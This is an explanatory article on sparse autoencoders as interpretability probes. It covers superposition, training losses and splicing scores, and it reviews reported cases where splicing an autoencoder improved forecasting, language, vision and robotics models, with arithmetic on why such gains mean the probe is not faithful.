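# What It Means When an Interpretability Probe Improves the Model It Explains

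## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is it judged?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the inside of a larger one. It takes the numbers that the larger network computes partway through its work, rewrites them as a short list of active features, and rebuilds the original numbers from that list as closely as it can. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers use them as probes, in the sense of measuring instruments for another model. (Many papers also say "probe" for a classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, which is a different tool.)

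A common way to check a sparse autoencoder is to put the numbers it rebuilds back into the larger network and measure the change in performance. The network usually performs slightly worse. In some experiments it performs better, which means the autoencoder has changed the model it was meant to describe.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation.

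Each number in the vector is called a neuron, and a neuron often stands for more than one thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts from the view that networks represent properties as directions in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Using these extra directions causes interference, the unwanted overlap between directions that are not perpendicular. Interference does little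 harm if each property is rare, because two rare properties seldom appear together.

Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a very small network to represent five properties with two numbers. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

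*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions, each representing one property, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If one property is present with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t, and a reading along either of the others gives −t/2. Replacing negative readings with zero removes the two false ones, so three properties fit into two dimensions without error if only one appears at a time. If all three appear with equal strength, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

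It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular directions, rotated by 45 degrees, make both neurons respond to both properties without any superposition.

If a network does store information this way, the right units to study are its directions rather than its neurons. Researchers do not know the directions in advance, so they estimate them from a large sample of activations and call the full set of estimates the dictionary. When a dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions, each activation can be written as a weighted sum of those directions in infinitely many ways. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees, d₁, d₂ and d₃, sum to zero, so the vector 2d₁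 is also 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and 4d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃. Researchers look for a sum that uses few directions, because superposition works only if few properties are present at once, and because a short list is easier for a person to read. The second reason does not depend on the first. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

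### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Write x for an activation with n entries. The SAE first encodes it as a code f with M entries, where M is usually much larger than n:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix and the bias are numbers that training adjusts. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so many entries of the code can be exactly zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction, written x̂, by adding up dictionary directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code:

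$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} |f_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active and usually makes the reconstruction worse. Each direction dᵢ must have a length of one. Otherwise, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the code and stretching the directions to match. Neither term measures how the reconstruction affects the larger network's own task, predicting the next word.

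One entry of the code, together with its direction, is called a feature. The literature also uses "feature" for a property that the network itself stores, and the two need not match. Shi and colleagues call the entries "latents" for this reason. It is clearer to say "the SAE's features" or "the model's own features."

The penalty in this loss is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths of all features. It has a known side effect, which is that it lowers the strength of the active features as well as their number. Three later designs avoid or limit this:

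- The gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, splits the encoder into two parts. One part determines which features are active and the other estimates their strength, and the penalty applies only to the first.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, could therefore drop the penalty altogether and choose the number of active features directly.
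- The JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold of its own. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, let an entry through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and set it to zero if it does not. Their penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

Researchers now train SAEs on a large scale. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

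### An example by hand

Take an activation with two entries, x = (2, 0.5), and the three directions at 120 degrees:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder measures how far x points along each direction, with all biases at zero. The three readings are 2, −0.57 and −1.43. ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, so the code is f = (2, 0, 0), with one active feature. The decoder multiplies the first direction by 2 and returns x̂ = (2, 0).

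The SAE error is the original activation minus its reconstruction, here (0, 0.5). Its squared length is 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the training loss for this activation is 0.25 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.45.

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the missing 0.5 was something the later layers need or just clutter. In real models, the SAE error is far from random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly perform poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. The predictable part of the error isn't necessarily useful, though.

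### Splicing

Splicing replaces an activation with its reconstruction and lets the rest of the network run. The steps are as follows:

1. Run the original model on a text up to the chosen layer, and take the activation x at each token.
2. Pass x through the encoder and the decoder to get x̂.
3. Put x̂ in the place of x and discard the SAE error.
4. Let the remaining layers run, with their weights unchanged, until the model gives a probability to every possible next token.
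5. Compare these probabilities with those of an ordinary run on the same text.

The spliced model is the network with the reconstruction x̂ in place of x. Adding the SAE error back to x̂ would restore x exactly, and therefore the original output. Any difference between the outputs of the spliced model and the original model therefore comes only from the missing error.

### Four scores

Two of the four scores, the change in loss and loss recovered, are based on cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. The loss for each token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The overall loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

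Explained variance does not involve running the rest of the network at all. It compares the reconstruction with the activation, and takes as its yardstick a crude guess that always returns the mean activation x̄:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over a sample of activations. If the mean were zero, the reconstruction in the hand example would score 1 − 0.25/4.25, or 94%. Some papers report only the fraction on the right, called the fraction of variance unexplained.

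The change in loss compares how well the two models predict the real text:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

Loss recovered puts the same comparison on a scale. Its lower end is zero ablation, which means setting the activation to zero and letting the rest of the network run on that:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

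Loss recovered compares the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero (zero ablation). An SAE that always returns zero scores 0, and one that reconstructs perfectly scores 1. For example, if the original loss is 2.5, the spliced loss is 2.6 and the loss under zero ablation is 10.5 (invented numbers), the change in loss from splicing is 0.1, and loss recovered is (10.5 − 2.6)/(10.5 − 2.5) = 7.9/8, or about 99%.

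That figure makes the SAE look better than it is, because deleting an activation from a language model's main pathway does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale, yet the spliced model's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers set the lower end of the scale by replacing the activation with its mean instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two conventions.

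The last score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two models' full sets of probabilities. With p(v) for the probability that the original model gives to token v, and q(v) for that of the spliced model,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

and the score is the average over tokens in the text. It is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise. If the original model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens and the spliced model splits it evenly, the divergence is 0.02. The token that really came next does not enter the formula. KL divergence is thus a measure of output faithfulness, that is, of how closely the spliced model's outputs match the original's, right or wrong. Some researchers train SAEs to minimise it directly, in place of the reconstruction error. These are known as end-to-end SAEs.

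None of the four scores measures whether the features mean anything. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. In their extreme example, an SAE of unlimited width could give every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

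### The original loss as a floor

Researchers generally expect splicing to worsen performance, and their terms reflect this. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues define their main score as "the increase" in loss after splicing. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tune a language model around a finished SAE so that the spliced model's outputs come closer to the original's. Their plot of loss against training time labels the original loss of Gemma 2 2B, 2.4760, as "best achievable", which is natural for a method that aims to imitate the original model.

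Results from language models mostly support this. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.60 nats with one SAE in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. With three SAEs at different layers the loss was 3.55, and with five it was 9.88, which is worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency.

Two arguments also support the expectation. Training fitted the later layers to the activations that the earlier layers produce, so a substitute is likely to work less well with them. The SAE also computes x̂ from x alone, so it cannot add information about the next token that x lacked.

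Neither reason rules out a loss below the original when x̂ replaces x. The first is only a tendency. The second limits what an ideal computation could extract from x̂, but the later layers perform one particular computation, with fixed weights, and are not guaranteed to make the best use of x.

A model's performance sometimes improves slightly when an SAE is spliced in. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, spliced SAEs into PatchTST, a network that forecasts time series such as weather and electricity use. The forecasts became slightly worse in most settings but slightly better in a few. For weather at the longest range, the error fell by 0.16% with the largest dictionary. Yıldırım calls such improvements "consistent with mild denoising effects", but each model had only one random seed, so a change of this size could easily be chance.

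If the fall in loss is not due to chance, discarding the SAE error must have helped, because that error is the only difference between the two runs. The spliced model now predicts better than the original, so it is not a faithful copy. Yet its SAE would rank above one that reproduced the original exactly, both by the change in loss and by loss recovered. A researcher who wants better predictions can accept the gain, but one who wants to know how the original model works, including its mistakes, has to find out what the SAE removed and whether its features still describe the model.

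## When has splicing in a sparse autoencoder improved a model, and by how much?

Few researchers have reported that a model improved after they spliced in an SAE, and most of the reported gains are smaller than 1%. The most detailed evidence comes from Yıldırım's experiments on the forecasting network PatchTST, which cover 32 settings. For each setting, the paper also gives the error after deleting the same activations, which shows whether the SAE did anything that deletion would not.

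### The PatchTST experiments

PatchTST is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, but its tokens are short stretches of a time series instead of words. Yıldırım trained a small version with one layer instead of the published model's three. It uses the past 336 time steps to forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720. Four of the eight datasets cover weather, electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates. The other four contain measurements from electricity transformers (power-grid equipment), taken every hour in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1 and ETTm2.

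The SAEs work on activations inside the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each stretch separately and adds its result to the main pathway. These activations have 32 entries in the ETT and exchange-rate models, and up to 256 in the electricity model. For every setting, Yıldırım trained three SAEs with the L1 penalty, which had half, one, and four times as many features as the activation has entries. The spliced models forecast a test period that neither the network nor the SAE had seen in training. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and the actual value.

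With the largest dictionary, the error fell in 15 settings, rose in 16, and was unchanged to two decimal places of a percent in one. ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm2 had no rises, while the other five datasets had only four falls between them. The rises were bigger than the falls. On electricity use, the error rose by 1.7% to 2.9%, while the largest fall with this dictionary was 0.93%. The largest fall with any dictionary was 1.00%, on ETTm2 at 720 steps with the smallest one.

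Yıldırım was investigating whether PatchTST relies on superposition and concluded that it does not need to, partly because the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% in test error on average. Yıldırım also suggested in passing that some SAEs had a mild denoising effect, but did not test this.

### Splicing compared with deletion

Yıldırım also deleted the same activations by setting them to zero. This removes only the feed-forward block's contribution, so it is gentler than deleting an activation from a language model's main pathway. Even so, the error rose in 29 of the 32 settings according to the paper's table (its text gives 28), and it more than doubled for electricity use at 96 steps. The following table shows how deletion and splicing changed the test error in eight of the settings. A minus sign means a better forecast.

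| Dataset and horizon | Deletion | SAE, half width | SAE, equal width | SAE, four times width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, 96 | +7.2% | −0.48% | −0.74% | −0.45% |
| ETTh2, 192 | +0.7% | −0.47% | −0.34% | −0.44% |
| ETTh2, 336 | −0.9% | −0.94% | −0.96% | −0.93% |
| ETTh2, 720 | −0.7% | +0.04% | −0.06% | −0.02% |
| ETTm2, 192 | +8.3% | −0.33% | −0.29% | −0.36% |
| ETTm2, 720 | +0.2% | −1.00% | −0.62% | −0.74% |
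| Exchange, 192 | −6.6% | +0.28% | +0.49% | +0.63% |
| Electricity, 96 | +131.4% | +3.28% | +3.01% | +2.89% |

On ETTh2 at 336 steps, deleting the feed-forward block lowers the error by as much as splicing in any of the SAEs. The block was slightly increasing the error, so an SAE could have produced the gain by passing on less of the block's output. This case is therefore not evidence that the SAE separated a useful signal from noise. Loss recovered also can't be interpreted in the usual way here, because it assumes that deletion makes the model worse.

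At 96 steps, deleting the block worsens the forecast by 7.2%, yet all three SAEs improve the forecast. The SAEs must therefore have kept most of what makes the block useful, and removing the block cannot explain the gain. The same holds for ETTm2 at 192 steps, where deletion worsens the forecast by 8.3%.

Neither case proves that the SAE discarded the right parts of the block's output. Reducing the whole output by a fixed percentage might have worked just as well. If all the later steps are linear, the test error follows a parabola as the output goes from full strength to zero. If the error at zero is 7.2% above the original, the parabola can dip 0.45% below the original at about 80% of full strength. Multiplying every activation by 0.8 might then match the largest SAE without any dictionary. Yıldırım did not run this comparison, but the explanation is realistic because the L1 penalty is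 known to weaken active features.

The exchange-rate results at 192 steps are evidence against this as a complete explanation. Deleting the block lowers the error by 6.6%, so on the same assumption partly weakening it should lower the error too, but the SAEs raised it. On ETTh2 at 720 steps, deletion also helps, but the SAEs change almost nothing. Splicing in an SAE evidently does more than weaken the block, and it does not reliably remove what harms the forecast.

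### How far to trust the PatchTST gains

The results from the three SAEs for ETTh2 at 336 steps differ by at most 0.03 percentage points. Yıldırım trained the SAEs separately, so luck in training them is unlikely to explain the improvement. But all three use the same PatchTST model, trained with a single random seed, so the improvement may depend on that seed. The paper gives no error bars.

The 32 settings are not independent. ETTh2 and ETTm2 contain readings from the same electricity transformer at different intervals, and the five biggest gains all came from these two datasets with the largest dictionary. The pattern may be specific to that machine and the years in which the readings were taken.

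If the SAEs remove noise, it is also odd that dictionary size matters so little. On ETTh2 at 336 steps, the largest SAE averages about nine active features and the smallest about four. The largest also has a third less squared reconstruction error, yet both improve the forecast by the same amount. The improvement must come from something all three SAEs do, such as discarding the same part of the activation or weakening all of it. Varying the sparsity penalty would be a better test, since raising it should remove more noise at first and then do damage. Yıldırım trained SAEs at four penalties, but the paper reports only how many features stayed active, not the forecast errors.

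Another reason for caution is that the base model had room to improve. On ETTh2 at 336 steps, its error is 0.384, against 0.331 for the published PatchTST, which has three layers and settings tuned to each dataset. The largest SAE closes about 7% of that gap. On ETTm2 at 720 steps, the smallest SAE closes a much smaller gap entirely, lowering the error from 0.371 to the published 0.367. Yıldırım did not splice SAEs into the tuned model, so we don't know whether splicing would improve it. But poor tuning alone can't explain the gains, because the base model also trails the published one by 5% to 8% on road traffic, where splicing made the forecasts worse at every horizon.

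We would expect small effects in a network like this. When Yıldırım multiplied one of the ten most active features by five, the forecasts moved by only 0.031 standard deviations on average. If such a large change to a feature hardly matters, leaving out the SAE error will usually have little effect too, whether it helps or hurts.

### Removing features from Chronos

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, reports a larger gain in Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters, pretrained on many kinds of time series. Mishra trained TopK SAEs on the model, with 8,192 features each and 64 active at a time. The experiments added a step to plain splicing by setting one feature in the code to zero before decoding the rest. Mishra then put the result into the model and measured the change in forecast error on the ETT data, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).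 CRPS compares a forecast probability distribution with the value that followed, and a lower score is better.

All 392 of these single-feature ablations made the forecasts worse. Mishra concluded that the model uses every one of the features tested.

Mishra then cumulatively removed up to 64 features in three layers of the encoder (the half of the model that reads the past values). In an early layer the CRPS rose from 7.05 to 21.54, and in a middle layer from 2.61 to 25.32. In the last layer it fell from 3.62 to 2.73, an improvement of about 25%. Mishra suggests that this layer holds features that help with other kinds of pretraining data but worsen forecasts on ETT.

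The improvement did not recur in a larger run. The first run used 256 stretches of data with four sampled forecasts for each, and Mishra describes such runs as statistically limited. The second used 1,024 stretches with eight forecasts for each, and removed up to 200 features from the same layer. The CRPS barely changed, going from 3.59 to 3.58. This shows at most that removing the features does no harm, although Mishra treats it as confirmation.

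A more basic problem is that the paper gives no score for splicing in the complete SAE. Each single-feature ablation compares the original model with one that has the SAE spliced in and a feature removed, so every result includes the error that the SAE's reconstruction adds. In the bigger run, the 200 ablations raised the CRPS by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Two hundred different features are unlikely to matter almost equally, so the reconstruction probably raised the CRPS by about 2.37 and the choice of feature hardly affected it.

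If so, the original model's CRPS was roughly 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, and the best score after removing features in the smaller run, 2.73, is still more than twice as bad. Removing features may have undone some of the damage from the SAE without making Chronos better than it was before the splice. The uniform harm from single ablations would then be weak evidence that the model uses those 200 features. This is an inference from the published averages, and measuring CRPS with the SAE spliced in and every feature left in would settle it.

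*Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* found redundant components in the intermediate layers of several leading forecasting models with different designs, so it is not unusual for a deletion to do no harm. Unchanged performance after removing parts of such a model is therefore weak evidence that those parts were noise.

### Language models

Splicing a sparse autoencoder into a language model usually raises the model's loss. Delisle and Tan (2026) call this increase the "splice cost" in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

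Engels and colleagues tested which part of the SAE error raises the loss when an SAE is spliced into Gemma 2 9B. They split the error into its linearly predictable part and the rest, then added each part back to the reconstruction separately. Both parts reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than expected. Adding back a part that was mostly noise should have had no effect or made the predictions worse, so on balance the model uses both parts, although either could still contain a smaller harmful component.

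*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an exception. Its method selects among a model's layers and trains a sparse autoencoder on the result. With 56 or more active features, the spliced model had a lower loss than the original, which the paper calls the "reconstruction-better-than-original" effect. With 64, the loss recovered was 1.03, while all the other SAEs in the comparison stayed below 1.

A score of 1.03 means that splicing in the autoencoder lowered the loss by 3% of the amount that zero ablation raises it, which can be a large improvement. If zero ablation raises the loss by 8 nats from an original 2.5, the improvement would be 0.24 nats, or about a tenth of the original loss. That would be about ten times the best relative improvement in PatchTST.

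The method uses the next token as its target when selecting layers, which could leak the right answer into the reconstruction. *ScopeSAE* addresses this with control experiments and attributes the lower loss to the subspace of the activations that matters for prediction. Even without a leak, the selection favours information that helps predict the real text, so the resulting component could improve a model for the same reason that further training does. Ordinary SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations, so this result is poor evidence that they improve language models.

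### Other kinds of model

Outside forecasting and language, reported gains are few. Retrieval, where a model turns questions and passages into vectors and looks for the closest match, shows a clear loss. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, replaced these vectors with SAE reconstructions and measured how high the first relevant passage appeared in the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original vectors scored 0.411. The reconstructions scored 0.328 with 32 active features and 0.371 with 128. No layers follow the reconstruction, so the network cannot compensate for the error.

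The losses can be far greater in robotics. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, spliced SAEs into two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. One, OpenVLA, completed 68% of its simulated tasks without an SAE. With an SAE, it completed almost none at three of the four layers tested and 34.8% at the other, although every SAE explained more than 91% of the variance. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of values, so a small error can push it to the wrong value, and according to Jin and colleagues, such errors build up over a task.

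The other model, π0.5, produces continuous movements and tolerates splicing much better. Its success rate was about 96% to 97% before splicing and between 95.8% and 97.8% after, depending on the layer. The largest rise was one percentage point, or about four attempts out of 400. Results varied by several points between groups of tasks, so this rise does not count as a gain.

An SAE can also make π0.5 perform much worse. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) averaged the model's activations over 50 action tokens before passing them to the SAE. The success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE explained over 95% of the variance in the averaged activations. The averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

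Splicing in an SAE comes closest to having no effect in models of proteins and medical records. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the change in loss for the protein model ESM2-3B approached zero once more than about 100 features were active. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports loss recovered of 99.29%, 99.34% and 100.00% at three layers. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because that SAE had 727 active features on average for an activation with only 320 entries, so it was not compressing in the ordinary sense. It still left out about 4% of the variance, without measurably helping or hurting the model's performance.

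In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer trained on the diagnoses of about 500,000 people in the UK. Their SAEs preserved its top prediction in more than 98% of cases. They also tested whether reconstructions work better than the original activations as input to a classifier for treatment-resistant depression. Average precision was 0.124 with reconstructions and 0.127 with the original activations, a difference well within the uncertainty. If the SAE had removed noise that mattered for this task, the reconstructions should have done better.

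The evidence from vision is mixed. CLIP is a model that learns to match pictures with captions. *Sparse CLIP* notes that adding an SAE to it after training often lowers its performance on later tasks. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports improvements, but they come from suppressing chosen features. For example, suppressing blondness helps a classifier tell men from women in celebrity photographs, because it can no longer use hair colour as a shortcut. Unlike plain splicing, this method used the researchers' knowledge of which shortcut they wanted to remove.

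Plain splicing has lowered CLIP's loss in at least one informal experiment. The SAE was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and explained 86% of the variance with about 26 active features per picture. The spliced model matched ImageNet pictures to simple captions better than the original did. One plausible explanation is that CLIP was trained on a far larger and more varied collection. Its activations therefore contain much information that is useful on the wider internet but irrelevant to ImageNet, and an SAE trained only on ImageNet leaves out some of that irrelevant information. The SAE would then have adapted CLIP to a narrower task, much as Mishra suggests for the last layer of Chronos. This explanation fits PatchTST less well, since Yıldırım trained each network and its SAEs on the same dataset.

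## What do the faithfulness scores say when performance rises?

A spliced model that predicts better than the original is not a faithful copy, and the larger the gain, the larger the minimum difference between their outputs. This follows from the geometry of squared error for forecasting models and from the definition of cross-entropy for language models.

### A lower error means different forecasts

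Write y for the actual value, f for the original model's forecast and g for the spliced model's forecast. The root-mean-square (RMS) error is the square root of the mean squared error. It behaves like a distance between two long lists of numbers, so it obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from f to y is at most the distance from f to g plus the distance from g to y. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{RMS}(f-g)\;\ge\;\mathrm{RMS}(f-y)-\mathrm{RMS}(g-y)$$

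The two sets of forecasts therefore differ by at least the drop in RMS error. In the biggest PatchTST gain, on ETTm2 at 720 steps, the smallest SAE lowered the mean squared error from 0.3706 to about 0.3669. The RMS error fell from 0.609 to 0.606, so the forecasts must have moved by at least 0.003 standard deviations. This minimum is much smaller than the average change of 0.024 when Yıldırım multiplied one of the same model's most active features by five.

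The real departure could be much larger than the minimum. Expanding the squares shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}(g-y)^2-\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2=\mathbb{E}(g-f)^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)(g-f)\big]$$

The left side is the change in mean squared error. The first term on the right is the squared size of the departure, which always adds error. The second measures how well the changes align with the original model's errors. The error falls only if this alignment outweighs the departure, and a weak alignment is enough. In the ETTm2 example, the forecasts could have moved by 0.05, about 16 times the minimum, if the changes had a correlation of 0.1 with the original errors (calculated without subtracting the means). Yıldırım did not publish the distance between the two sets of forecasts, so we know only the minimum.

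### A lower loss means the model was wrong

For a language model, let t(v) be the true probability that token v comes next in a given context. As before, p is the original model's set of probabilities and q the spliced model's. The expected loss of each model is the unpredictability of the text itself, H(t), plus the model's KL divergence from the truth:

$$L_{\text{original}}=\mathbb{E}\big[H(t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,p)\big],\qquad L_{\text{spliced}}=\mathbb{E}\big[H(t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,q)\big]$$

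H(t) cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta L=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,p)\big]$$

KL divergence is never negative, so a splice can't lower the loss by more than the original model's divergence from the true distribution. A splice can therefore lower the loss only where the original model's probabilities are wrong, except by luck on a finite sample.

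"Wrong" here means wrong for the text on which the researcher measures the loss. A model with perfect probabilities for the whole internet could still improve on a narrower collection, which is one explanation for CLIP's gain on ImageNet.

The same change in loss can also be written with the original model as the reference:

$$\Delta L=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v \big(t(v)-p(v)\big)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\Big]$$

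As with squared error, the change in loss equals a measure of departure from the model minus a term for how well the changes line up with the model's mistakes. If the model makes no mistakes, then t equals p, the last term disappears, and the change in loss equals the KL divergence. For real models, the change in loss and the KL divergence differ, although people sometimes treat them as the same score.

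Suppose the true probabilities of two tokens are 0.8 and 0.2, and the original model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. One SAE moves the model to 0.7 and 0.3. The expected loss falls by 0.066 nats, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.023. A second SAE instead moves the original model to 0.5 and 0.5. The loss rises by 0.101, and the divergence is 0.020. The two SAEs change the model by about the same amount, but judged by loss, the first looks better than a perfect copy and the second looks clearly worse.

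### Loss recovered in PatchTST

Loss recovered, the share of the damage from deletion that a reconstruction avoids, is harder to interpret when performance rises. The formula is easier to follow in this form:

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{\text{change in loss from splicing}}{\text{change in loss from deletion}}$$

The score exceeds 100% whenever the two changes have opposite signs. This happens if splicing helps and deletion hurts, or if splicing hurts and deletion helps. The table below gives the score for four PatchTST settings, calculated from the mean squared errors that Yıldırım published for the largest dictionary.

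| Dataset and horizon | Original error | After deletion | After splicing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, 96 | 0.2923 | 0.3132 | 0.2910 | 106% |
| ETTh2, 336 | 0.3839 | 0.3803 | 0.3803 | 1% |
| Exchange, 192 | 0.1911 | 0.1785 | 0.1923 | 110% |
| ETTm2, 720 | 0.3706 | 0.3712 | 0.3679 | about 560% |

On ETTh2 at 96 steps, deletion raises the error by 0.0209 and splicing lowers it by 0.0013, so the score is 106%. At 336 steps, splicing improves the forecast by twice as much in relative terms, but the score drops to 1%. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the SAE had destroyed the forecast. The score is so low because deletion also lowers the error here, which makes the denominator negative, and splicing lowers it by nearly the same amount, which puts the numerator close to zero.

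The exchange-rate SAE made the forecasts worse, yet it scores higher than the SAE for ETTh2 at 96 steps. On ETTm2 at 720 steps, deletion changes the error by only 0.0006, and dividing by such a small number inflates the score. Rounding in the published errors alone means the score could be anywhere from about 490% to 650%.

Researchers knew about this problem before they applied the score to SAEs. *Causal scrubbing* describes a method that tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations that are unimportant under the explanation with activations from other inputs. Its appendix notes that the percentage of loss recovered can be negative or exceed 100%, and calls the percentage an "arithmetic aid" that is not very meaningful as a fraction. The paper treats scores closer to 100% as more consistent with the model, so by that standard 106% is slightly worse than 100% and no better than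 94%.

The appendix also explains how deletion can improve a model by accident. Suppose that setting a component to its average makes a forecasting model's predictions larger. This lowers the error on data where the model usually guesses too low, even if the component has nothing to do with the task, and raises it on data where the model guesses too high. The fall in error after deletion on ETTh2 at 336 steps could have a similar cause, so it doesn't prove that the feed-forward block had learned something harmful.

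### Gains and losses on different inputs cancel

The change in loss and loss recovered both compare average losses. If the original model's loss is 2 nats on each of two texts, and splicing changes the losses to 1 and 3, the average is still 2. The change in loss is therefore zero and loss recovered is 100%, even though the spliced model behaves differently on both texts.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, found this kind of cancellation when testing the method on small artificial problems with known answers. The altered model did better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average recovered the full loss even though the explanation was false. Looking at the loss on each input separately exposes the problem.

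A small gain can also result from cancellation. A 0.5% fall in average error could come from a 0.5% improvement everywhere, or from large improvements on some inputs and almost equally large losses on others. In the second case, the SAE has changed the model far more than its score suggests. The PatchTST results don't rule this out because they include only averages over the whole test period.

Even the loss on a single token can miss a change. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) gives the example of an original and a spliced model that have the same loss because they assign the same probability to the correct token, although the other tokens they rate as most likely are completely different.

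### Scores that use the model as the reference

KL divergence avoids these problems because it compares the two models directly, so an improvement on one input cannot offset a deterioration on another. An SAE that improves the model gets a positive divergence, just like one that damages it. But the divergence does not show whether the model got better or worse, so researchers also need to report the change in loss.

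It is also hard to know how large a divergence is acceptable. To get a baseline for SAEs in GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random vector at the same distance from it as the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by both KL divergence and loss, so the SAEs' errors lay in directions to which the model was unusually sensitive.

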